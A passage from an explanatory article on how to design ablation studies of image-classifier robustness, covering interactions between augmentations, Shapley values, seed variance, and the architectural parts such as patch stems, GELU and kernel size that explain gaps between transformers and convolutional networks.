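A developer might reasonably ask why it matters whether the images are unfamiliar. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of language models, acknowledges a similar objection, that developers could aim to include all common tasks in the training data instead of building models that cope with new ones. For the motorway camera, having a million foggy photographs in the training set is an advantage. If the network reads traffic correctly in fog, it doesn't matter to the operator whether it learned to do so from foggy photographs or from other images.

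This is a good defence of training on familiar damage, and even of ImageNet-C as a test of common conditions, but it works only for conditions that someone has thought to include. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that models such as CLIP need harder tests because they will encounter new kinds of images in use. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of a condition that could make a driving system fail despite good scores on the usual corruptions. Once the operator knows glare is a problem, real footage of it is a better test than any artificial distortion. Until then, results on dissimilar corruptions are some of the little evidence available, and good results on fog and noise are a poor substitute for them.

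## How must an ablation study be designed to identify a cause?

An ablation study can identify the cause of a difference in robustness only if the versions of the network it compares differ in just one relevant way. Gupta and Passerone describe the usual procedure, in which researchers train a network with every technique, then retrain it without one technique at a time and compare the results. Their example combines PGD-based adversarial training, weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and random cropping of the training images. It takes four training runs, one with all three techniques and three that each leave one out.

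If robust accuracy were 45% in the full run and 40% without weight decay, this procedure would give an estimated effect of 5 percentage points for weight decay. But that estimate comes from one pair of runs and applies only when weight decay is combined with adversarial training and random cropping.

### Which properties can an experimenter change?

Gupta and Passerone also list properties of models and data that an ablation study might examine. Researchers can set some of these properties before training, but others result from training and can only be correlated with robustness.

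| Property | Can it be ablated? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, activation function, batch normalization | Yes | The change may also affect size, computation or the best learning rate |
| Loss, regularization, initial weights, optimizer | Yes | The best value of one setting often depends on the others |
| Choice and amount of training data, including generated images | Yes | More data usually raises clean accuracy too |
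| Number of classes, image resolution | Yes | The task or the meaning of a perturbation limit changes |
| Activity of neurons and channels | Only by a lesion in a trained network | The network cannot adapt to the loss |
| Uncertainty, shape of the decision boundary, statistics of hidden layers | No | They depend on all the choices above |
| Accuracy on clean, corrupted or transformed images | No | These are the outcomes |

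Suppose networks with flatter decision boundaries are more robust. Augmentation might cause both, without the flatness causing the robustness. A researcher can add a penalty on curvature and then ablate it, but the penalty may change more than curvature. Curvature becomes a more convincing explanation if several unrelated methods reduce it by similar amounts and improve robustness by similar amounts.

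### Why removing one element at a time can mislead

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 with all eight combinations of three augmentation methods. RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations, such as rotations and colour changes. MixUp blends two whole images, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and both methods mix the labels to match. They tested the trained networks against an attack that covers up to 10% of an image with textured patches chosen to cause an error.

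| RandAugment | MixUp | CutMix | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| Yes | – | – | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| – | Yes | – | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| – | – | Yes | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 76.4 | 48.6 |

Adding MixUp alone to plain training raises accuracy by 11.8 points, more than twice the gain from adding RandAugment alone. But when all three methods are used together, removing MixUp raises accuracy from 48.6% to 52.4%, so MixUp seems to lower accuracy by 3.8 points. Both results are correct, because MixUp's effect depends on which other methods are used.

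Most of the conflict is between MixUp and CutMix. If their separate gains added up, the two together would reach $19.7+11.8+29.4=60.9\%$, but they reach only 39.8%. This shortfall of 21.1 points is their interaction. One possible reason is that when both methods are on, the standard training code for DeiT applies only one of them, at random, to each batch of images, so switching on MixUp halves the amount of CutMix. If Bai and colleagues used the same code for ResNet-50, part of MixUp's apparent harm comes from the reduced use of CutMix.

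The first row may also differ from the rows with two or three methods in its learning-rate schedule. Its clean accuracy matches that of a network trained with a stepwise schedule, whereas theirs matches that of networks trained with a smooth (cosine) schedule. The gains over plain training may therefore include a small effect of the schedule.

Removing one element at a time is bad at detecting redundant elements. If two methods each add 10 points alone but only 10 together, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly discard both.

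The methods in Gupta and Passerone's example can interact too. When Bai and colleagues combined adversarial training with all three augmentations, DeiT-small reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. When they gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs (passes through the training images), the model reached about 44%. Removing augmentation from the failed run would have made it look incompatible with adversarial training, when the problem was applying it at full strength from the start.

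### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total gain among the methods by averaging over every order in which one could switch them on. With three methods there are six orders. MixUp comes first in two of them and adds 11.8 points each time. It adds 7.4 points when it follows only RandAugment and loses 9.3 when it follows only CutMix. In the remaining two orders it comes last and loses 3.8. Its Shapley value is therefore

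$$\phi_{\text{MixUp}}=\frac{11.8+11.8+7.4-9.3-3.8-3.8}{6}\approx 2.4$$

For a set $N$ of $n$ methods, where $v(S)$ is the accuracy with only the methods in $S$ switched on, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey that applies the same idea to training examples, describes it as the leave-one-out effect averaged over all subsets.

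| Method | Gain when added first | Gain when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 4.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| MixUp | 11.8 | −3.8 | 2.4 |
| CutMix | 29.4 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Sum | 45.8 | 21.9 | 28.9 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the gain from using all three methods, $48.6-19.7=28.9$ points (apart from rounding). *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because they divide every interaction equally among the methods involved.

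This equal division is a convention, and it can hide what a decision-maker needs to know. MixUp does not add 2.4 points in any of the four settings in the table, and it should be left out if CutMix is on. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of $X_1+2X_2X_3$. When all three inputs change from 0 to 1, each gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ back would lower the result by 2 and changing $X_1$ back would lower it by only 1. An ablation report should therefore include the accuracy of every combination as well as the averages.

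The values also depend on the baseline. Augmentation can be switched off, but a network needs some activation function, so an ablation of GELU needs a replacement such as ReLU. Wever and colleagues define another version of the calculation, in which every set of methods gets its best available settings. If "off" is an allowed setting, MixUp can't lower the score. Applying this version to the table raises MixUp's value to 5.2 and lowers RandAugment's to 3.2. The best combination doesn't include MixUp, but MixUp's value is still positive because it is a fair substitute when CutMix is unavailable.

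Testing every combination of $n$ methods takes $2^n$ training runs, or 1,024 for ten methods. Wever and colleagues found that single effects and small groups explained most improvements in their experiments on hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Testing only plain training, the ten single methods and their 45 pairs would take 56 runs, but this shortcut is risky when interactions are strong. In the augmentation table, the single and pairwise effects predict 38.7% for all three methods together, which is almost 10 points too low.

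An interaction measured on one test may not hold on another. On ImageNet-C, removing MixUp from the full set worsened the score by 2.3 points and removing CutMix improved it by 1.7. Both effects had the opposite sign under the patch attack.

### Equal size and a fair training recipe

A new component often adds weights or computation, and a larger network may be more robust simply because it is larger. Bai and colleagues criticize earlier work for comparing ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with a ViT-B that has about 86 million. They used DeiT-small instead, which has about 22 million, and trained both networks for 100 epochs. But networks with equal numbers of weights don't always need equal computation. Halving the patch size of a vision transformer barely changes its number of weights but gives it four times as many patches to process.

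The training recipe can matter more than the component. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a method that keeps the half of a network's stem filters whose outputs change least when images are altered, and replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies. They tested it with a standard recipe and with a modern one, which for ResNet-50 means 600 epochs instead of 90 and much stronger augmentation.

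| Network and recipe | mCE without the method | mCE with the method | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 72.4 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 66.5 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| MobileNetV2, standard | 86.2 | 84.9 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV2, modern | 86.1 | 78.5 | 7.6 |

Of the 15.2-point improvement from the familiar ResNet-50 score of 76.7 to the new method's score under the modern recipe, 10.2 points come from the recipe rather than the method. The method's benefit can also depend on the recipe. For MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, the modern recipe alone made almost no difference, but the method's benefit was much larger under it.

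Using the same training recipe for both versions is the simplest control, but it favours the version the recipe was developed for. Tuning a recipe for each version is fairer for comparing what they can achieve, provided that both get the same number of attempts. Bai and colleagues tried both. ResNet-50 scored 57.9 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) with its own recipe and 55.6 with DeiT's. They then adjusted the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer and the augmentation in turn, which lowered the score to 52.3.

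This stepwise search has the same weakness as removing one element at a time. They rejected DeiT's optimizer before adding any augmentation, so they could have missed a combination of the two that works well. They also chose the best recipe using the same altered test sets on which they reported its results. That gave ResNet-50 an advantage, but DeiT-small still did better on those sets, so the bias doesn't explain their conclusion in favour of the transformer.

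### Should clean accuracy be equal?

After 100 epochs, Bai and colleagues' two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. After 300 epochs, DeiT-small led ResNet-50 by 79.9% to 78.1%. Bai and colleagues considered this comparison unfair and replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-101. ResNet-101 reached 80.2%, close to DeiT-small's accuracy, but it has about 45 million weights, so they had to give up equal size.

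Clean accuracy is harder to control than size because it partly results from the change under test. Suppose a new stem helps a network recognise vehicles in all weather. Stopping its training early to match the old network's clean accuracy would remove part of the stem's effect and add a difference in training time, so the matched result would not show the whole effect. Fully training both versions and reporting both accuracies avoids this problem.

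### How much do random seeds matter?

A random seed determines a network's initial weights, the order of its training images and the random choices in augmentation. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger ResNet pre-trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how they initialized the new weights. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. The corruptions are at severity 5.

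| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Under pixelation, the difference in accuracy between two ResNet-50s trained identically except for the seed has a standard deviation of $2.4\times\sqrt2\approx3.4$ points. A component that seems to add 3 points in a single pair of runs may therefore have no effect. Clean accuracy doesn't help to identify the networks that do well by chance, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy on each corruption. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the spread to underspecification: many different networks fit the training task equally well, and the seed determines which one training produces.

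More test images would not remove this spread. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separates real differences between networks from luck on a particular set of $n$ images:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_i)\right)$$

The first term in brackets is the variance of the test error between training runs. The second is the variance expected if the networks' errors on different images were independent. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and the expected standard deviation was 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.033. For 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 on ordinary images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. One run may be enough to estimate clean accuracy, but estimating accuracy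 on unfamiliar images requires several.

Certified robustness can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The standard deviation across the networks was 0.057 points for accuracy, but 28.9 points for the share of images certified as robust at a perturbation limit of 0.007. Le and Cao point out that 11 papers claimed improvements in certified robustness of at most 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals.

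That comparison probably exaggerates the problem for those papers. The ten networks had no special training for certification, and the chosen limit fell in a range where the average certified share dropped steeply, from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so slight differences between networks had large effects. Still, Le and Cao are right that picking the best seed doesn't solve the problem. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the networks' results on two halves of the test images had a correlation as low as 0.31.

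Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how seed variation affects an ordinary ablation. Their ResNet-18 had 32.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C without their method, 33.5% with only the step that selects stable filters, and 34.8% after adding the copying step. Across eight seeds, the full method scored between 34.2% and 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. All eight runs beat the single baseline run, so the method as a whole probably helps. The separate gains of 0.6 points from selection and 1.3 points from copying are much less certain.

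A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $d$ the smallest difference worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With $s=1.0$, a difference of 1.3 points needs about 10 runs of each and a difference of 0.6 needs about 44.

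Few researchers have the resources for that, but they can report the uncertainty. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of a recognition system on ImageNet-R with three seeds each. One variant beat another by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. The paper concludes that the close averages do not establish equal performance. With the same spread and ten seeds, the interval would shrink to about ±0.2 points around the average difference.

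### Corruptions kept out of model selection

Yang and colleagues compared several versions of their method on ImageNet-C before choosing the default settings. To find stable filters, they also changed the contrast and added noise, both of which resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. Part of the improvement on ImageNet-C could therefore be specific to its corruptions.

Their other results support this suspicion. For ResNet-50 with the standard recipe, the mCE improved by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 3.9 when they applied the same corruptions to the new photographs of ImageNetV2. It improved by only 1.2 on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, a difference they would have missed if they had tested only on new photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the method improved the score by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsened it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

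### Retraining networks or comparing published ones

Researchers can avoid retraining networks by looking for patterns among published ones. Kim and colleagues did both. Some of the published networks they compared form closely matched pairs, such as ViT-B networks with different patch sizes. These comparisons are close to an ablation, but each network in a pair has only one seed, and the ViT-B with larger patches does much less computation.

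Other pairs of networks are further from an ablation. Vision transformers trained on labelled images differ from CLIP's in their data, training objective and image preprocessing, and any of these confounders could explain a gap in robustness. Published networks are also not a random sample. Their designers usually selected them for clean accuracy, and new components often appear together with new training recipes. Adding more networks from the same few families doesn't remove these confounders.

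In controlled experiments, Kim and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on five smaller image collections, with five seeds for each version. They began with four variants of the network that differ in several details. On photographs of pets, two of these variants scored 38.1% and 36.1% under noise, but the standard deviations between seeds were above 10 points, so their order is uncertain. They then changed only the type of pooling in the stem, which tests a specific cause instead of several changes at once.

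Retraining gives better evidence of cause than a survey of published networks, but usually for only one architecture and a few datasets. A survey covers many training recipes and includes models too expensive for most laboratories to retrain. It is most useful for finding a component worth testing and for checking whether an effect found by retraining also appears in other networks.

### A compact protocol

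1. Before training, write down the component, its replacement, the main test and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. List everything else that the replacement changes, such as the number of weights, computation or the amount of another augmentation. Match these where possible and measure the rest.
3. Train every combination of the few components most likely to interact. If that costs too much, test at least the plain version, each component alone, each pair and the full set.
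4. Use one recipe to measure an effect within that recipe. To compare the best that each version can do, tune both with the same number of attempts.
5. Make all choices using development corruptions, then run the final test once on corruptions of a different kind.
6. Train the baseline with about five seeds to estimate the spread, and use it to decide how many runs each version needs. Give the baseline as many seeds as the new version.
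7. Publish clean accuracy and accuracy on each corruption for every run, including failed ones, with a confidence interval for each difference. State the number of weights, the computation, the training time and how many settings were tried.

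## Which parts of the architecture account for robustness?

Early comparisons suggested that self-attention made vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. For example, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformers' failures, reports that one transformer reached 28.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while a comparable large ResNet reached 6.5%. The review notes that many early claims rested on unfair comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. As researchers controlled more of these differences, they found that simpler parts, such as the stem and the activation function, explained much of the gap.

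### ResNet-50 against DeiT-small

Bai and colleagues matched the two networks in size and clean accuracy and tuned ResNet-50's training recipe. They then tried knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities. All the networks in the table have a clean accuracy of 76% to 77%.

| Network | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
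|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, own recipe | 57.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 52.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-small | 54.2 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-small | 48.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-small, taught by ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 10.9 | 11.9 |

Bai and colleagues label the ImageNet-C scores mCE, but the values are probably plain average error rates. Their score of 57.9 is much closer to the original ResNet-50's average error of about 61% than to its mCE of 76.7.

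The training recipe accounts for 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the two networks on ImageNet-C. Neither a better recipe nor a transformer as teacher closed the rest of the gap, so Bai and colleagues tested the architecture. They built a hybrid about as large as ResNet-50 by feeding features from a ResNet-18 into a small transformer. Trained with the same recipe, the hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-small. They concluded that the "self-attention-like" architecture was key to robustness.

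The hybrid experiment supports the claim that transformer blocks help robustness, but it can't show which part of the block is responsible because it adds whole blocks. Besides self-attention, a transformer block contains an MLP, GELU and layer normalization, and it has fewer activation and normalization layers than a ResNet block.

### GELU and adversarial training

The transformer's advantage disappeared under attack. Without adversarial training, DeiT-small had 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 17.8% under AutoAttack with a tiny perturbation limit of 0.001, but both fell to 0% at the usual limit of 4/255. Bai and colleagues therefore trained both networks on attacked images.

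| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-small | GELU | 66.5 | 35.5 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.1 points, to the same level as DeiT-small. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to GELU's smoothness. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes gradually. Adversarial training finds its altered images by following gradients, and a jump in slope makes the gradient at one point a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. This probably mattered a lot here because the training attack took only one step.

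Other parts of the transformer's training recipe did not transfer. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with DeiT's optimizer, AdamW. DeiT-small lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack when trained with ResNet's recipe. The closest match between the two architectures therefore came from giving each a suitable recipe and changing one small component.

The patch attack gave a similar result. With suitable augmentation, ResNet-50 overtook DeiT-small, which had 47.7% accuracy.

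### Convolutional networks with a transformer's stem

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) tests whether convolutional networks without attention can match DeiT-small on shifted images. It introduces four ResNet variants that use depth-wise convolution, in which each kernel reads one feature map instead of all of them. The variants use the saved computation for more feature maps and more blocks.

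The first variant, ResNet-DW, keeps ResNet's block, which is narrow in the middle. The other three use inverted blocks, which widen to four times as many feature maps and then narrow again. These three differ in whether the depth-wise convolution comes before the widening, between the widening and the narrowing, or after the narrowing.

All four networks used DeiT's 300-epoch training recipe and about as much computation as DeiT-small. Their clean accuracy was 79.6% to 80.0%, almost the same as DeiT-small's 79.8%, but their ImageNet-C error was 47.7% to 50.1%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-small. The robustness gap between the architectures remained, so Wang and colleagues could try to close it by changing one part of the architecture at a time.

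They began with the stem, replacing ResNet's 7×7 convolution and max pooling with square patches that do not overlap. For ResNet-DW, the results depended strongly on patch size:

| Stem of ResNet-DW | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7 | 50.1 | 41.3 |
| 4×4 patches | 79.6 | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| 8×8 patches | 79.9 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| 16×16 patches | 78.5 | 44.3 | 44.8 |

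Whether cutting the image into patches improves robustness depends on the patch size. With 4×4 patches, ResNet-DW became slightly less robust, but with 16×16 patches, the ImageNet-C error fell by 5.8 points. Clean accuracy also fell, by 1.2 points, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement.

A larger patch changes more than the stem's kernel. With 16×16 patches, the network works on a 14×14 grid from the start instead of a 56×56 grid, and Wang and colleagues added blocks later in the network to keep the computation equal. To help separate these effects, they also built a stem from four 3×3 convolutions, each with a stride of 2, which shrinks the image by the same factor of 16 but in overlapping steps. The table gives averages over the four networks, calculated from the published results.

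| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8 | 48.7 | 11.6 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions | 79.5 | 48.0 | 16.5 |
| 16×16 patches | 78.1 | 43.6 | 16.9 |

Stacked convolutions gave almost all the benefit of patches on Stylized-ImageNet, so that benefit probably comes from shrinking the image early. They gave very little of it on ImageNet-C, where lowering the error on corrupted images seems to require a single large kernel that processes each patch in one step.

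### Removing activation layers

A ResNet block normally has three activation layers, one after each convolution, while a transformer block has only one, inside the MLP. Wang and colleagues removed two of the three in each of their networks. The table shows ImageNet-C error, and bold marks the positions where the data is widest.

| Block | All three (%) | Only the first (%) | Only the second (%) | Only the third (%) |
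|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 50.1 | 58.6 | 60.5 | **50.5** |
| Inverted, depth-wise in the middle | 47.7 | **46.4** | **48.5** | 59.5 |
| Inverted, depth-wise at the start | 47.9 | 65.0 | **47.3** | 64.4 |
| Inverted, depth-wise at the end | 49.0 | **46.6** | 63.3 | 65.1 |

Removing two activation layers can badly damage the network, depending on which two are removed. In the third row, keeping only the first activation raises the error by 17 points and lowers clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%. In all seven failures, the only activation is where the data is narrow. This is probably because two convolutions with no activation between them amount to one linear operation, so if the first widens the data and the second immediately narrows it, the extra width is wasted.

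A single activation in the best position lowered the error by 0.6 to 2.4 points in three networks and raised it by 0.4 points in ResNet-DW. Someone who tried only one position could have concluded, depending on which one, that activation layers are essential for robustness or that most of them are harmful.

Wang and colleagues then also removed two of the three normalization layers, keeping the one after the first convolution. This changed the error by −1.2, +0.6, −2.3 and −0.2 points in the four networks. The +0.6 may come from a misprint, because the published table gives an identical row of results for a different block. These differences are small, but removing the layers also made training up to 23% faster.

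### Combining the changes

The last change enlarged the depth-wise kernels from 3×3 to 11×11, or to 7×7 in the one network where 11×11 made training unstable. Self-attention can link distant parts of an image in one step, and a large kernel partly reproduces this. On a 14×14 grid, an 11×11 kernel covers most of the image.

Larger kernels alone generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with little further gain at the largest sizes. Their benefit is less clear when combined with the other changes. The published results include numbers for seven of the eight combinations, and the table averages these over the four networks.

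| 16×16 patches | Large kernels | Fewer activation and normalization layers | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 79.8 | 48.7 |
| Yes | – | – | 78.1 | 43.6 |
| – | – | Yes | 80.2 | 46.9 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 78.6 | 42.8 |
| Yes | – | Yes | 79.2 | 41.7 |
| – | Yes | Yes | 81.0 | 44.6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 79.4 | 41.7 |

Removing patches from the full design raises the error by 2.9 points, and restoring the extra activation and normalization layers raises it by about 1. Going back to small kernels makes no difference on average, but large kernels help on Stylized-ImageNet, where the full design scores 19.4% with them and 17.6% without.

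The patch stem alone closes about five points of the six-point gap between the original networks and DeiT-small. With all three changes, the convolutional networks did better than DeiT-small on ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their mean ImageNet-C errors over three seeds were 41.2% to 41.9%. DeiT-small's 42.8% comes from a single run, so these results are better evidence that the convolutional networks match it than that they beat it.

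With DeiT-small as teacher, the four redesigned networks had errors of 41.0% to 42.4%, while the original versions stayed at 47.9% to 50.8%. Distillation barely affected either group. ResNet-50's earlier failure to learn robustness from a transformer therefore suggests an architectural cause, but the missing part need not be attention.

ImageNet-A is the main exception. DeiT-small scored 19.9% accuracy on it, while the redesigned networks scored 11.8% to 14.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, and the gap narrowed when they enlarged the images from 224 to 320 pixels. ImageNet-A also consists of photos that ResNet-50 misclassified, which may put networks derived from ResNet at a disadvantage.

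Attention does not guarantee robustness either. Swin-T, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, had an ImageNet-C error of 48.4% in the same paper, about the same as the unmodified convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, had a lower error, 41.6%.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt under attack

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, repeated the steps that turn ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, but trained each network adversarially against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. They then tested each network on the same kind of attack and on a kind not used in training, $\ell_2$ attacks with a limit of 2.

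| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$ robust accuracy (%) | $\ell_2$ robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With a patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With both | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| With both and wider depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |

GELU and the patch stem interact strongly. Their separate effects on $\ell_\infty$ robustness add up to less than one point, but together they add 5.3 points. A researcher who tested each change alone on ResNet-50 would have rejected the patch stem for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, although it adds 3.8 points once GELU is present.

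The patch stem's effect on $\ell_2$ robustness is much larger, at 18.7 points. Croce and Hein conjecture that this is because each patch contains few values. For a change $x$ with $d$ values,

$$\|x\|_\infty\le\|x\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

so the two norms are more alike when $d$ is small. ConvNeXt's 4×4 patches have 48 colour values each, while ResNet's 7×7 kernel reads 147. The upper factor $\sqrt d$ therefore falls from about 12 to 7. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation, for example by varying the patch size.

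The remaining steps towards ConvNeXt had mixed effects. Inverted blocks lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 2.2 points and $\ell_2$ accuracy by 10.4. Removing activation and normalization layers then lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by another 1.8 points but raised $\ell_2$ accuracy by 8.1. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization raised $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 2.5 points and $\ell_2$ accuracy by 2.2. Each result comes from one short training run of 16 epochs and a test on 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

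Croce and Hein trained a few of the networks for longer (100 epochs), which gives firmer evidence for the main changes. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, and adding the patch stem and depth-wise convolutions raised this to 44.0%. ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the modified ResNet-50 needed up to three attack steps during training to stay stable, while the ordinary one used two.

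The transformers kept an advantage on attacks they had not trained against. The adversarially trained DeiT-small from Bai and colleagues had only 35.6% $\ell_\infty$ accuracy in this test, but its $\ell_2$ accuracy was 40.1%, compared with 34.3% for the modified ResNet-50 and 30.6% for ConvNeXt-T. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, DeiT-small scored 21.7%, while the two convolutional networks scored 11.2% and 9.2%. Some of this difference may come from DeiT-small's separate training recipe.

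### Gaussian noise in pretrained networks and controlled runs

Kim and colleagues studied only Gaussian noise and tried to explain its effects mathematically. Their ranking of 1,174 pretrained networks suggested that larger patches and smaller input images improve robustness, and that CLIP's transformers are less robust than those trained on labelled images.

The evidence from the rankings is stronger for smaller images than for larger patches. Larger patches look better only by rank difference, since the network with larger patches was less accurate under noise in every pair in the main comparison. In 9 of 12 pairs, the network with smaller images was more accurate under noise despite being less accurate on clean images. For one ViT-B, raising the image size from 224 to 384 pixels increased clean accuracy from 81.8% to 84.2% but lowered accuracy under noise from 60.9% to 54.9%.

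In their controlled runs with ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues also varied the stem kernel and the image size, adding noise only at test time. Larger kernels and smaller images both improved accuracy under noise. Unlike the rankings alone, these runs support the claim that both changes cause the improvement in ResNet-50.

The results for patches in transformers and kernels in ResNet-50 don't necessarily conflict. A transformer with smaller patches processes many more of them, so it does far more computation, which may outweigh any extra noise. When Wang and colleagues kept computation about equal, larger patches helped.

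### Why a larger kernel can reduce noise

Suppose every pixel has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a $k\times k$ kernel takes the plain average of the pixels it covers. Each of its $k^2$ weights is $1/k^2$. Variances of independent noise add up after multiplication by the squared weights, so the output noise has variance

$$k^2\cdot\frac{1}{k^4}\,\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

Averaging over a 3×3 window leaves 1/9 of the noise energy, and averaging over a 7×7 window leaves 1/49. Doubling the patch size from 16 to 32 would leave a quarter as much noise energy as before.

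Kim and colleagues extend this to other kernels that mainly pass low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image. Let $r$ be the frequency and $\hat K_k(r)$ the strength with which the kernel passes it. They assume that

$$|\hat K_k(r)|\le(1+\beta k r)^{-1-\delta}$$

for some positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$, so a larger kernel blocks more of the high frequencies. White noise has equal energy at all frequencies. The share that gets through, $\gamma(k)$, therefore comes from adding up the squared strengths over the two-dimensional frequency plane. In a continuous version of the argument, with $c$ a constant and $u=kr$,

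$$\gamma(k)\le c\int_0^\infty r\,(1+\beta k r)^{-2-2\delta}\,dr=\frac{c}{k^2}\int_0^\infty u\,(1+\beta u)^{-2-2\delta}\,du$$

The last integral is finite and doesn't depend on $k$, so the noise energy falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$. The same reasoning applies to shrinking an image after smoothing it. Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel, provided the noise was there beforehand.

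The theorem's main weakness is its assumption about the kernel. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption for plain averages and Gaussian blurs, but a trained stem also contains kernels that detect edges and fine texture, which have to pass high frequencies. Averaging can also remove detail that the network needs, and the theorem does not cover accuracy.

The experiments cover only Gaussian noise. An appendix sketches how parts of the theory might extend to shot noise and to random black and white pixels, but the argument doesn't apply to most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Fog, for example, changes whole regions of an image gradually, so a kernel that averages neighbouring pixels would remove almost none of it.

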